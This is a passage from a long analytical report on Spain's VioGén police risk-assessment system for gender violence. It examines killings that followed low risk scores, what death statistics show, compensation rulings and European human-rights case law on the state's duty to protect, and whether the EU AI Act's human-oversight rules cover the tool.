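So the low grade may have been a fair estimate of the danger to Prats herself, which is what it was meant to measure. The judge then used it in a decision about her daughters. A higher grade might have changed that decision, although the judge had other reasons too. Any police protection it triggered would have helped less, because patrols near Prats's home could not have protected the girls at their father's. To protect them, an officer needed to tell the court plainly about the threat to the children, whatever the risk level.

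Prats spoke about the case before a parliamentary committee on 15 June 2026. According to the official record of the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), Spain's lower house, she said that in 2021 the State had acknowledged a systemic failure. She said this acknowledgement was her reparation, but that it was of little use to her because the same failures kept happening. Six months after her daughters' deaths, when the risk assessment had already changed, another father killed his child during a visit.

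A committee member had asked whether anyone had faced disciplinary proceedings. Prats described the acknowledgement in reply but mentioned no proceedings. She criticised judges, prosecutors, lawyers, schools and social services. As she described it, the acknowledgement concerns the whole system, so it is not an official finding that the officer should have raised the score.

### The totals

The usual statistics on deaths after a VioGén assessment count only women, so they leave out Prats's daughters. The main figures come from The Star's reprint, AlgorithmWatch, and *Spain Uses an Algorithm to Rank Women's Safety, but It Sometimes Fails* (Diss and Wilson, 2025), a report for Australia's ABC News. *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) gives official figures for 2026.

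| Period | Women killed | Their risk levels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 15 who had reported the man | 14 at low or "not appreciated" | AlgorithmWatch, citing a leaked judicial document |
| Reports from 2010 to 2022 | 98 whose level is known | 55 at low or "not appreciated" | The Star |
| 2007 to mid-2024 | 247 assessed, out of 990 killed | Ministry declined to disclose them | The Star |
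| 2007 to December 2025 | 274 registered in VioGén | "Dozens" at low or no risk | Diss and Wilson |
| 2026, to 23 November | 13 with earlier complaints, out of 47 killed | No totals published | Elia |

The ministry points out that the 247 deaths amount to about 0.03 per cent of the 814,000 women who had reported violence. It also objects to judging VioGén by the risk levels assigned to women who were later killed. Some killings came more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner from the man the police had assessed. Both objections are reasonable. The ministry could resolve them by publishing, for each woman killed, the date of her last assessment, her risk level at the time and whether the assessment concerned the man who killed her.

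A less reliable figure appears in Diss and Wilson, who write that Eticas found 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had received a score of medium, low or negligible. Eticas Foundation's *The External Audit of the VioGen System* instead says that 71 murdered women "had previously filed a report". Women killed before VioGén began in 2007 cannot have had a score. The 71 also cannot be a complete count of women who had complained, since the Valencia team found 84 from 2015 to 2021 alone.

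### What 55 of 98 means

The New York Times took its figure from a judicial agency's reports, published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. The 55 women at the two lowest levels make up 56 per cent of the 98. Whether that is a bad result for the tool depends on how many women had those levels in the first place. In November 2024 they accounted for about 85 per cent of more than 100,000 active cases, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Suppose, for illustration, that the 98 deaths had occurred among 100,000 cases divided in that way:

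lowest levels: 55 / 85,000 ≈ 65 deaths per 100,000 cases

medium and above: 43 / 15,000 ≈ 287 deaths per 100,000 cases

ratio: 287 / 65 ≈ 4.4

If the levels had been unrelated to killings, about 83 of the 98 women would have been at the lowest levels, rather than 55. The score, together with any changes officers made to it, did separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones. But more than half of the women killed were at the levels where the police offered the least protection. An officer can reasonably take a low score to mean that a woman is in less danger than one graded medium, but not that few of the women killed are graded low.

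The ratio of 4.4 is a rough estimate. With 98 deaths, chance could put it between about 3 and 6.6. The deaths and the cases also come from different years. At the end of 2015, 94 per cent of active cases were at the two lowest levels, which would make the ratio about 12. At the end of 2021, the share was about 87 per cent, which would make it a little over 5.

Other problems affect the ratio in ways that are hard to measure:

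- Women at medium and above had more police protection. If it prevented some killings, the difference in underlying danger was larger than the ratio suggests.
- Some of the women may have had inactive cases when they died. The calculation would count their deaths, probably at the lowest levels, but leave out the hundreds of thousands of other inactive cases. This would also make the ratio too small.
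- Levels tend to fall as a case goes on. If the judicial reports used each woman's first level, while the 85 per cent describes current levels, some women count as medium among the deaths who would count as low among the active cases. This would make the ratio too large.

The leaked figures for 2014 suggest a less useful score. Fourteen of the 15 deaths, or 93 per cent, were in cases at the two lowest levels, almost exactly those levels' share of all active cases a year later. On those numbers, the levels did not help identify the women who would be killed. Fifteen deaths are too few to show that the system was useless, but the result fits the ministry's finding that the main scale hardly predicted killings. The H-scale came into use only in 2019, so a large share of the 98 deaths probably predate it. The figure of 55 out of 98 therefore does not measure how well VioGén 2 identifies women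 in mortal danger, and no published figure seems to do so.

### Killings in 2025 and 2026

For the most recent years, risk levels have become public only case by case. In January 2025 Lina Guillen, a mother of four from near Málaga, told the police that her estranged husband had threatened her that day. VioGén rated her risk as medium, and a court refused a restraining order. She died within three weeks. Diss and Wilson report that her estranged husband allegedly strangled her and set fire to the house with the children inside, and that he has been charged.

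BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* covers the Guillen case. According to NDTV, a high grade would have brought a police follow-up within a week, which might have made a difference. Isabel Espejo, the chief inspector who heads the National Police's family and women's unit in Málaga, conceded that VioGén sometimes fails but denied that this had led to the murder. Because Guillen was graded medium rather than low, a figure like 55 of 98 would not include her death as a failure. But the officer had to decide the same thing as in a low-score case, whether something she said justified raising the grade one level.

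On 4 January 2026, a 61-year-old man killed his former partner, Pilar, 38, in Quesada, Jaén province. *Asesinadas por violencia de género en España en 2026* (de Grado Alonso, 2026) reports that she was registered in VioGén and he was under a restraining order for earlier assaults. Her risk level was low, according to *Quesada killing puts VioGén 'low risk' rating under scrutiny* (In Spain News, 2026). The relationship had ended more than a year before. Without the date and contents of her last reassessment, it is impossible to say whether an officer overlooked anything.

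High risk ratings have also preceded killings. The National Police had placed a woman in Madrid on maximum alert after three complaints of abuse, but her former partner still killed her, according to Público's *La familia de una mujer asesinada en Madrid por su expareja reclamará* (2026). Overriding a low score can help only if the protection that comes with the higher level works.

Maialen Mazón was pregnant with twins when her husband killed her in Vitoria, in the Basque Country, in 2023. The case came to trial in May 2026. The VioGén police system had rated her high risk, but the Basque police, the Ertzaintza, considered her low risk, according to Orain's *The murder of Maialen Mazon caused the Ertzaintza to change its protocol* (2026). A later Orain report (2026) gives the VioGén level as extreme. A victims' association has accused the Ertzaintza of a "terrible mistake" in lowering the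 grade. Basque officers are not allowed to lower the result of their own tool, so the lower grade probably came from a new assessment with a different formula, not an officer's override. The Ertzaintza had known at times that the couple were living together despite a restraining order. After her death, it changed its protocol for such orders.

The share of women killed who had gone to the police can look very different depending on when a report appears. Six of the ten women killed in January and February 2026 had done so, which caused an outcry, according to DW (2026), but that high share was mostly a result of small numbers. By mid-September the figure was 12 of 37, and by late November it was 13 of 47, or 28 per cent, close to the long-term share of 25 per cent (247 of 990).

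### Why a death is weak evidence about an override

Six weeks before Eva Jaular's former boyfriend killed her and their baby daughter in 2021, he stuck a knife into the sofa cushion beside her and said "look how well it sticks". VioGén had rated her risk as low. Knowing that he killed them makes the incident look like a clear reason for an officer to have raised the rating, but nobody has counted the men who did something similar and did not go on to kill.

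Even if a sign were ten times as common among women who are killed as among other women on police files, seeing it would raise the estimated risk of a killing only from about 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 1,000. An officer who overrode the score every time this sign appeared would almost never learn that doing so had saved a life. The override could still be right, because it might prevent many lesser assaults and because a few patrols are a small burden compared with a death. But a woman's death does not prove that leaving her rated low risk was unreasonable on the evidence available that night.

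Death records also leave out the successes. If an officer raises a woman's risk level to medium and a patrol deters her husband, no file records that a killing was prevented. The closest evidence is anecdotal. A woman whom The Star calls Luz was repeatedly graded low because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell everything to the police, some of whom she knew personally. After she worked with a specialised lawyer, her level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. Her attacker later went to prison. It is unclear from the account whether an officer overrode the score or fuller answers raised it, and nobody knows what would have happened if her level had stayed low.

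AlgorithmWatch describes a man in Seville whom VioGén had graded high risk and who wore a tracking wristband. The police saw the signal moving fast towards the woman's home and broke in as he was trying to suffocate her with a pillow. This is good evidence that a high grade can save someone, but it does not show that an officer's override saved her. To learn whether overrides save lives, researchers would need to compare women whose risk level officers raised with similar women whose level they left alone, including all the survivors in both groups.

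About three quarters of the women killed since 2007 had never gone to the police, so there was no score for an officer to defer to. Deference can explain at most some of the remaining deaths, and only those in which the officer had a reason to doubt the score. Outsiders may be able to find out more about the Hemid and Prats cases than about most others, since newspapers are more likely to investigate a death when relatives are willing to talk and documents exist.

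### Who reviews the deaths

Spain has at least two kinds of homicide review. The judicial agency's reports cover a year's killings and have included the risk levels of women who had filed complaints. The figure of 55 of 98 comes from these reports. Other teams examine individual killings in detail, and the Interior Ministry's researchers used their material in the four-year study behind the H-scale.

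Gemma Galdon, the founder of Eticas, told Diss and Wilson that VioGén's engineers never had data on what happened to women after they were scored, so they did not re-examine the system when a woman was killed. Her claim is too broad, given how the ministry built the H-scale. López-Ossorio, the ministry's psychologist, told them that VioGén had become better at detecting lethal cases over the years. The addition of a warning for children after the Castellón killings also suggests that individual deaths can lead to changes in the tool.

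Galdon's criticism is more convincing when applied to officers' decisions. Most of the women in the H-scale study had never reported the man, so designers could learn a good deal from it about which men kill, but very little about why an officer accepted a low score. Finding that out would require reviewing the original answers, the information the police had or could easily have obtained, and what happened between the last assessment and the killing. López-Ossorio himself told Diss and Wilson that officers who have used the tool a lot tend to trust its result, so reviewers have good reason to ask the officer about it.

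England and Wales use a more public procedure. Since 2011, the Domestic Violence, Crime and Victims Act 2004 has required local authorities, police and other agencies to hold a domestic homicide review when someone aged 16 or over appears to have died from violence, abuse or neglect by a partner, former partner, relative or member of the same household. An independent chair leads a panel that reconstructs each agency's contact with the victim and the perpetrator, usually with help from the family. The panel then writes an anonymised report with recommendations. The agencies normally publish the report after the Home Office checks its quality.

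The reviews are meant to learn lessons rather than assign blame, which should make it easier for officers to explain their decisions frankly. They also cover victims who never contacted the police, so they can uncover warnings that reached only a doctor or a neighbour. Officers in England and Wales mostly set the risk grade themselves, so these reviews reveal little about deference to a computed score. A Spanish version could reveal more about it if it published the automatic level, the final level and the officer's reasons. In Hemid's case, it would also have established whether anyone told the police that her husband had moved in less than 500 metres away.

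## Courts and liability: who answers for a death after a low score

When a man kills a woman whom the police had graded as low risk, Spanish law lets her family claim compensation from the administration without suing the officer who accepted the score. In September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a court that hears claims against ministries, ordered the Interior Ministry to pay €180,000 to one such family. The judges found that the officers had not investigated the case properly, but did not examine VioGén's formula.

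### Who controlled what

Several people and bodies make decisions between a complaint and a killing, with different powers and different information.

| Who | What they control | What they can know |
|---|---|---|
| Officer on the case | The interview, the search for other evidence, the answers on the form, any rise in the level | What the woman says and what others would say if asked, but not the formula's weights |
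| Supervisor | Staff for patrols and surveillance | The file, and how many cases each officer has |
| Police force | Training, staffing, specialised units | Workloads and recurring mistakes |
| Interior Ministry | The questions, weights and cut-offs, and the rule against lowering a level | Error rates, and how often officers accept the score |
| Judge | Restraining orders and the father's visits to children | The police report, what both parties say in court, and a forensic assessment if the judge requests one |

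Supervisors and forces largely determine how much an officer can find out. A Guardia Civil commander in Seville told the New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive there every day. According to The Star, a police union said that in some places one officer deals with more than 100 victims. An officer with that workload may never have time to phone the neighbours.

The ministry has the best view of the overall pattern. It has known since at least 2018 that officers rarely change the score, so it could expect them to leave many of the formula's errors uncorrected. It is also in charge of the Guardia Civil and the National Police, but not the local forces that use VioGén, whose officers work for town councils.

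The police grade does not bind the judge, but Magro Servet, a Supreme Court judge, writes in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (2021) that it is specialised information that helps a judge decide whether a woman is in danger. According to the same paper, judges grant 71 per cent of requested protection orders.

Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, goes further and argues that VioGén's suggestion becomes a concealed decision. The article argues that a judge cannot decide with full independence when given a category such as "low risk" and no way to inspect how the system produced it. Part of the evidence is weak, since the article relies on the old 95 per cent figure and misreports the New York Times count of low-risk deaths as 55 of 247, when it was 55 of 98. The argument also underrates the other information a judge has, since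 the judge had much more than a score in the case that led to the 2020 ruling.

### Stefany González Escarramán, near Seville, 2016

In September 2016 Stefany González Escarramán, who was 26, went to the Guardia Civil in Sanlúcar la Mayor, a town near Seville. Her husband had punched her in the face, choked her and thrown things at her, including a kitchen ladle that hit their three-year-old child. Officers interviewed her for about five hours, according to The Star. VioGén then graded her risk as "not appreciated", the lowest level at the time, and the officers did not change the rating.

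The next day she went to court with a swollen black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the VioGén result and her husband's lack of a criminal record. A duty lawyer was with her, but nobody appealed. About a month later her husband stabbed her to death in front of their two children. The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family after Guardia Civil failed* (2020) reports that he received a 28-year prison sentence and killed himself in May 2020.

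The judge relied partly on the score when refusing the order. The refusal then left the police with no deadline for reassessing her, because the rules set none for a woman rated "not appreciated" who had no court protection. Officers could even make her case inactive.

On 22 September her husband walked uninvited into the municipal equality office in Olivares, where staff were interviewing her. They recorded that she turned pale, trembled, wept and wet herself. She told them that he had tried to kill her with a knife after she refused sex, and that he had wanted to kill his first wife with his service weapon when he was a policeman in the Dominican Republic. The office and the Guardia Civil were in contact on 10 October, six days before the killing, but the Guardia Civil did not change her risk grade.

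These later details come from the judgment as Magro Servet reports it, with the names changed. The town, the dates and the injuries match the newspaper's account of González Escarramán.

### The claim against the ministry

Spain's constitution gives people a right to compensation for harm caused by the running of public services, and a 2015 law sets out the conditions. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez (2023), in *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres*, explain that the claimant need not prove that an official was at fault, since the law covers the "normal or abnormal" running of a service. The claimant must still show actual harm to an identifiable person, a causal link to the service, and that the person had no legal duty to bear the harm. The state owes nothing if the victim or a third party was the sole cause.

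The killer in these cases is always a third party, so the argument is mostly about causation. González Escarramán's parents and children claimed a total of €375,739. The Council of State, which advises the government on such claims, recommended rejecting their claim. Its majority did not think the Guardia Civil's risk grade had caused the death, and suggested that the family might instead have a claim for judicial error. According to a dissenting opinion, the grading was negligent.

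The Audiencia Nacional sided with the dissent on 30 September 2020. It reasoned that if the officers had recognised the danger, the police would have given González Escarramán at least some protection, which could have prevented her death. The court did not require her family to prove that protection *would* have prevented it.

The court awarded €70,000 to each of the two children and €20,000 to each parent, in total 48 per cent of the claim. It took into account that the parents lived in Santo Domingo, that the household had depended mainly on the husband, and that the claimants had not shown how they reached their figures. It also considered that the killer and the judge's refusal had contributed to the death.

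The judgment is ambiguous about fault, but on the more plausible reading, a low score followed by a death is not enough to make the state liable. The court's reasons concern what the officers failed to do, and it said that the state is not liable in place of every murderer who cannot pay. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez likewise conclude that in VioGén cases the state is liable only if it failed in its duty to protect. However, the court also described a liability that would apply even if the police had worked normally. Taken literally, this would entitle the family of every woman killed after a complaint to compensation.

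They also propose that, when causation is uncertain, the state should pay in proportion to the probability that correct grading would have prevented the harm, and in full if that probability is above 80 per cent. If the loss were worth €200,000 and a medium grade would have had a 30 per cent chance of saving the woman, her family would receive €60,000.

This is fairer than all or nothing, but nobody knows these probabilities. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez place the 2020 case above 80 per cent because the grade should have been high or extreme instead of "not appreciated". But the size of that error doesn't show how likely the correct grade was to save her. Even when the grade is high, the police watch the man only some of the time. Oddly, the proposal also means that the less effective police protection is, the less the state pays for failing to provide it.

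### What the court examined

The Audiencia Nacional accepted that the officers had formally followed the protocol. It asked whether the lowest grade was an adequate estimate of the danger, and relied on evidence that the dissent in the Council of State had collected:

- A medical report recorded abrasions on her neck and chest and injuries around her left eye and cheek, which matched her account. Her husband claimed that she had attacked him, but he had no injuries.
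- His mother saw the attack and tried to separate them. Officers could also have looked for neighbours who knew about the previous six months.
- She mentioned an earlier complaint about threats with a knife, since withdrawn.
- She said that he had forced her to have sex.
- A 1981 treaty allowed Spain to ask the Dominican Republic for his criminal record.

According to the dissent, a proper inquiry would have led to a grade of high or extreme.

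Much of this list concerns poor investigation rather than deference to a score. VioGén's form has questions about forced sex and the use of weapons. If the officers answered "yes" to these and the system still returned its lowest level, the formula failed badly and they should have noticed. If they answered "no" or left them unanswered, they produced the low score themselves. The judgment, as Magro Servet reports it, does not establish which happened. According to the dissent, there was no trace of the completed forms in the file, which is hard to reconcile with the court's view that the officers had followed the protocol.

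A future court could have an expert correct the officers' answers and run the formula again, though the ministry would have to cooperate. If the result rose to high, the officers' answers caused the low grade. If it stayed at the bottom, the formula was at fault, and the court could then ask whether the officers should have overridden it. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez say they cannot rule out an error in the formula in this case because outsiders cannot check its result.

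The dissent also treats the woman's violent death as proof that the grade was wrong. The death alone does not prove this, but the rest of the evidence does not depend on that argument. The officers already had much of that evidence when they graded her risk, and they could have obtained more in the month before she died.

The case did not cover the judge's refusal, because Spanish law requires a separate finding of judicial error before anyone can claim compensation for a court's decision. The judge had known about the forced sex. The written refusal mentions it, followed by "(sic)", which the dissent found indefensible. The opacity of the risk formula does not explain why the judge gave so little weight to a plain allegation of rape.

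Magro Servet names no officer and mentions no disciplinary or criminal proceedings. Under the 2015 law, the ministry can recover compensation from the officials responsible only if they acted with intent or gross negligence. It would be hard to call accepting a score grossly negligent if officers nearly always do it. The term might apply more easily to doing nothing after the equality office's reports.

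### Other claims

In 2023 García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez described the 2020 judgment as the only one of its kind. An earlier precedent concerned the courts rather than a police tool. In 2003 a man killed his seven-year-old daughter during a court-approved visit, although her mother, Ángela González Carreño, had repeatedly asked for protection. A United Nations committee found against Spain in 2014. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia nº 1263/2018 de TS, Sala 3ª, de lo Contencioso-Administrativo* (2018) ordered the state to pay González Carreño €600,000 for the malfunctioning of the justice system, 15 years after her daughter's death.

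Itziar Prats's daughters were killed by their father in Castellón after VioGén had returned a low score. She obtained compensation without a court judgment. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez report that the Council of State's 2021 opinion in her case found a chain of errors involving the algorithm, the officers and the legal professionals. It particularly emphasized that the police had used an outdated version of VioGén when a newer one existed. The opinion goes further than the 2020 judgment because it treats the tool as part of the cause. But the finding concerns which version the police used, so it is little help in judging whether either formula was sound.

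Some claims do not involve a low score. The family of the woman killed in Madrid while the police had her on maximum alert plans to seek compensation from the state, according to Público. Since the police did not underrate the danger, the family will presumably have to show that the police did not provide the protection that went with the alert.

Público's *Abierto juicio oral a un policía de Santander por accesos a VioGén* (2026) reports that a judge has sent a Santander police officer to trial for looking up a victim in VioGén whom he was not assigned to protect. The charge does not concern a death after a low score. Prosecutors want a sentence of four and a half years, and the judge has made the city council liable for damages if the officer cannot pay.

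The small number of known judgments does not show that failures are rare. GREVIO, the expert group that monitors the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women, complained in 2020 that Spain had supplied no data on court cases against the state for failing to take preventive measures. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez take this as a sign that officials do not answer for such failures, but it might equally mean that nobody was counting the cases.

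### What European human rights law requires

Families who lose in the Spanish courts can turn to the European Court of Human Rights. Its basic test comes from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a case about a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, wounded him and killed his father. Under this test, a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crimes, and did not take reasonable steps that might have averted it. The Court found no violation in *Osman*.

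A low score does not give the state a complete defence under this test. The authorities "ought to have known" whatever ordinary inquiries would have revealed, so they cannot rely on a low score that resulted from their failure to make those inquiries. A high score could make a family's case easier, because when VioGén marks a case as potentially lethal and sends a warning to the judge, it leaves a written record that the state knew about the danger.

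A family also does not have to prove that protection would have worked. In *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), the Court held that it was enough if the missing measures could have changed the outcome or reduced the harm. The Audiencia Nacional reasoned similarly in 2020.

In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), the Court's Grand Chamber set out how authorities must assess risk. A woman had reported her husband for violence and threats, and the police barred him from the home. Three days later he shot their son at school. The Grand Chamber held that authorities must carry out an "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive" assessment, looking for information themselves and not relying only on the victim's view of the danger. A standard checklist can help, but the judgement of trained officers remains essential. By ten votes to seven, the Court found no violation, because the authorities had responded quickly and could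 not have recognised a threat to the boy's life at school.

Suppose an officer in Spain interviews the woman, telephones her sister, checks the man's record, finds nothing that the form leaves out and accepts a score of "low". That would probably satisfy *Kurt* even if the man later killed her, because the Court requires only reasonable care. An officer who types in the woman's answers, speaks to nobody else and accepts the same score would probably fall short. Officers relied on the woman's account alone in more than half of the cases in the Madrid follow-up study, which is a more serious problem under *Kurt* than a low override rate.

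It is less clear whether police do enough if they inquire properly but then accept the score without thinking. "Autonomous" in *Kurt* means independent of the victim's opinion, and the case did not involve a computed score. The Spanish government could argue that a formula its own ministry designed and tested *is* the authorities' assessment. But the Court also relied on officers' judgement, and a formula cannot account for facts the form does not cover. If an officer knew that the man was sleeping in his car outside the woman's flat and accepted a "low" score without considering this, the assessment was not comprehensive. The state's position would be weaker still if a threat to the children was obvious, as it was in the recordings that Prats took to the police.

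García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez point out that VioGén's questions cover many of the factors the Court listed in *Opuz*, such as threats, weapons and past violence, and suggest that the tool therefore brings Spain into line with the Court's requirements. This is true of the form itself, but the González Escarramán case shows that the form achieves little if nobody checks the answers.

### Should the officer answer, or the ministry?

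VioGén's protocol makes the officer responsible for the final decision. A good argument for this is that only the officer has met the woman and may know things the form leaves out. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez write that officers cannot use an algorithm as an excuse when they could have raised the risk level or told the court what they had found.

Officers cannot lower a risk level, see the weights behind the score or choose their workload, and they are often right to accept the score. An officer who investigates properly and finds no reason to doubt a low score acts reasonably in accepting it, even if the woman is later attacked. It is therefore fairer to hold officers responsible for the quality of their inquiry and for ignoring specific warnings than for the outcome.

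Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame for something he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted by The Star, similarly says that people credit the system when it succeeds and blame the humans who monitor it when it fails. In 2024, after former partners killed three women within 24 hours, one of whom VioGén had rated low risk, Spain's interior minister said he had "absolute confidence" in the system.

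The 2020 judgment partly fits Elish's description, because the court criticised the Guardia Civil post and did not examine the formula. But Elish's argument is about people with very little control, and those officers had a good deal. They chose whom to interview and had a month to revise the grade. The ministry also paid the compensation. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén, worries about the opposite effect. She told the New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". Either could happen, depending on whether a court looks only at the officer or only at the score.

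García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez want the ministry to answer for mistakes by both the tool and the officers, since it designed VioGén and the police forces fill in the forms. The family would not have to find out which was at fault. The 2015 law excuses the state for harm that nobody could have foreseen given the knowledge of the time, but they argue that this defence should not apply, because the errors of such systems are well known. The same argument could cover deference, because the ministry has itself reported how rarely officers disagree with the system and could therefore have foreseen that an officer would accept a wrong score.

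This is the best of the three approaches for families, but it works less well when local police are involved. If a municipal officer filled in the form, the ministry might blame the officer's answers while the town council blamed the formula, leaving the family caught between them.

The strongest objection is that a ministry that had to pay for every death after a low score, but not for unnecessary protection, could reduce its liability by lowering the cut-offs. If it moved a quarter of the 89,479 low-risk cases up to medium, the medium group would grow from 16,115 to about 38,500. With the same number of officers, each woman in that group, including those in the most danger, would get less than half as much of their time. Limiting liability to negligent design or a negligent inquiry would weaken this incentive.

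Courts can make the ministry pay and also establish who made the mistake. The 2020 judgment did this only partly, because the judges never found out how the officers had filled in the form. The ministry therefore could not tell from the ruling whether it needed to retrain its officers or change its formula.

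## What the EU AI Act's human oversight rules require, tested on this record

The 2020 judgment dealt with one death, four years after it happened. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules in advance for how people must supervise high-risk AI systems. Supervisors must be able to understand and monitor a system, disregard its output, and stop it. It is uncertain whether the Act covers VioGén. If it does, the oversight duties will probably not bind the Spanish police until August 2030. An older data protection law for the police already applies.

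### Is VioGén an AI system?

Annex III of the Act lists police tools for assessing a person's risk of becoming the victim of a crime among the high-risk uses of AI. The European Commission includes domestic violence risk assessment under this use on its *Law Enforcement* guidance page and calls such tools a "classic example." Because these tools involve profiling, they do not qualify for the Act's exemption for systems that pose no significant risk.

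Having an officer make the final decision does not take a system out of the high-risk category either. According to the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, treat a system's intended purpose as decisive, regardless of human involvement.

Annex III covers only AI systems. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations.

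According to the current protocol, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025*, VioGén does not use machine learning or change its criteria or cut-offs as it operates. The ministry concludes that police officers therefore make the decisions. That does not follow, because officers can accept a formula's result unthinkingly whether or not the formula changes.

The word "may" in Article 3 makes it optional for an AI system to adapt after deployment, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) confirm. The University of Valencia team led by Martínez Garay reads the article as requiring adaptiveness, and concludes that VioGén falls outside the Act. That conclusion could still be right, because VioGén may not "infer" in the required sense.

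The European Commission looks mainly at how developers built a system to decide whether it makes inferences. Software that only executes rules "defined solely by natural persons" is not AI. VioGén does not quite fit that description. Its H-scale flags potentially lethal cases, and the ministry's researchers calculated the scale's weights, such as 8.1 points for a suicide threat, from data on past killings instead of having experts choose them. The Commission describes supervised learning, a common kind of machine learning, as learning a pattern from examples with known outcomes and then applying it to new cases. Calculating the H-scale's 13 weights is a very simple version of this.

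VioGén's simplicity is the best argument that it falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system. The Commission's guidelines exclude some systems that infer only narrowly, because their capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output is limited. The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression, though in a passage about tools that speed up mathematical optimisation. Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025), a post on a legal blog, lists basic data processing tools as another exclusion. The guidelines also exclude very simple predictors, such as one that always forecasts the historical average. A weighted sum of yes-or-no answers is more complex than an average but much simpler than a spam filter, the Commission's example of supervised learning.

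Arguing that experts chose the weights themselves would not necessarily help the ministry, because the Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI. Those systems only applied doctors' encoded knowledge to a patient's symptoms.

Both readings are defensible, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which is right, since the guidelines are not binding. The case for including VioGén seems slightly better, because its weights came from data and the danger that an officer will accept a wrong score does not depend on how complicated the formula is. Sanz Gallardo treats VioGén 2 as a high-risk AI system but does not examine the definition.

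Whether the Act covers VioGén would become clearer if the ministry changed the formula. Martínez Garay's team reports that work is under way to add AI to VioGén on a modest scale to improve its predictions. In *Machine Learning for Risk Assessment in Gender-Based Crime*, González-Prieto and colleagues (2021) had already trained a machine-learning model on more than 40,000 reports from an official database and proposed combining it with the existing formula to allow a gradual transition. If the ministry adopted such a model, freezing it before officers used it would not keep it outside the Act, because the Commission also considers how developers built the system.

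### When the duties would apply

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

| Date | What applies | Effect on VioGén, if it is an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition, most of the bans and the duty to promote AI literacy | The literacy duty already applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
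| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | They apply only if the ministry significantly changes the design from this date |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | The ministry and the police must comply in any case |

The Act bans using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. This ban probably does not affect VioGén, because its assessments start from a report of specific acts.

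VioGén 2 has been in use since June 2025, so it would count as an existing system. According to the recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), any significant design change after the 2027 date triggers full compliance. This gives the ministry a reason to launch any machine-learning version before then. A version launched in November 2027 would have until August 2030 to comply, while the same version launched in January 2028 would have to comply immediately. It is unclear whether new weights for the same questions would be a significant change.

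The AI literacy duty is weak because organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to drop the duty on organisations, and that the European Parliament insisted on keeping a reworded version.

There is little official guidance on human oversight. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on it, and the European Union cited late guidance and technical standards as one reason for postponing the rules. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines cover which systems are high-risk, not how to supervise them. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding practical guide to human oversight.

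### What officers must be able to understand

Martínez Garay's team suggests that public bodies should use the Act's requirements as a guide even where they are not yet binding. Article 14 covers how providers design high-risk systems, and Article 26 covers how deployers use them. The ministry would be VioGén's provider, and the police forces would be its deployers. Since the National Police and the Guardia Civil belong to the ministry, it would in practice be responsible for much of what both articles require.

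Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions. The protocol helps a little by explaining that "low" means roughly the average risk among women who have reported a partner. An officer would also need to know how often women at each level are attacked again, how quickly the forecast goes out of date, and how badly the main scale predicts killings. Researchers have answered these questions only for older forms, and the forms in use since 2025 seem to have no published follow-up results.

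The overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, which is difficult when the weights are secret. The Ministerio del Interior requires officers to tell each woman her risk level and the most important indicators in her case. An officer who cannot see the weights has to guess which indicators those are, and could easily tell a woman that her husband's jealousy was the main warning sign when the published version of the H-scale gives about four times as much weight to his losing his job. VioGén's users have a manual that explains each indicator, but it mainly helps them fill in the form.

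A reasonable argument for hiding the weights while officers answer the questions is that an officer who knew one more "yes" would bring patrols might let that influence the answer. But the ministry could show which answers contributed most to the score once the form was final, and publish the error rates without revealing any weights.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The instruction that introduced VioGén 2 makes training compulsory for everyone with access to the system, with attendance records, proof of passing and periodic renewal. The training must cover data protection, but the training clauses do not mention automation bias.

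Under the protocol, officers handling complex cases should look for a mismatch between the woman's view of her danger, the level on the reassessment form and the evaluator's own opinion. This comparison could alert an officer that the score is wrong, but the ministry presents it mainly as a way to detect that the woman has misjudged the risk.

Article 14 requires that officers be able to depart from a score but sets no minimum for how often they do, so a low override rate would not in itself breach it. Sanz Gallardo takes the old 95 per cent figure as a sign that oversight has become a formality. That figure is a good reason for a regulator to ask questions, but it does not prove a breach.

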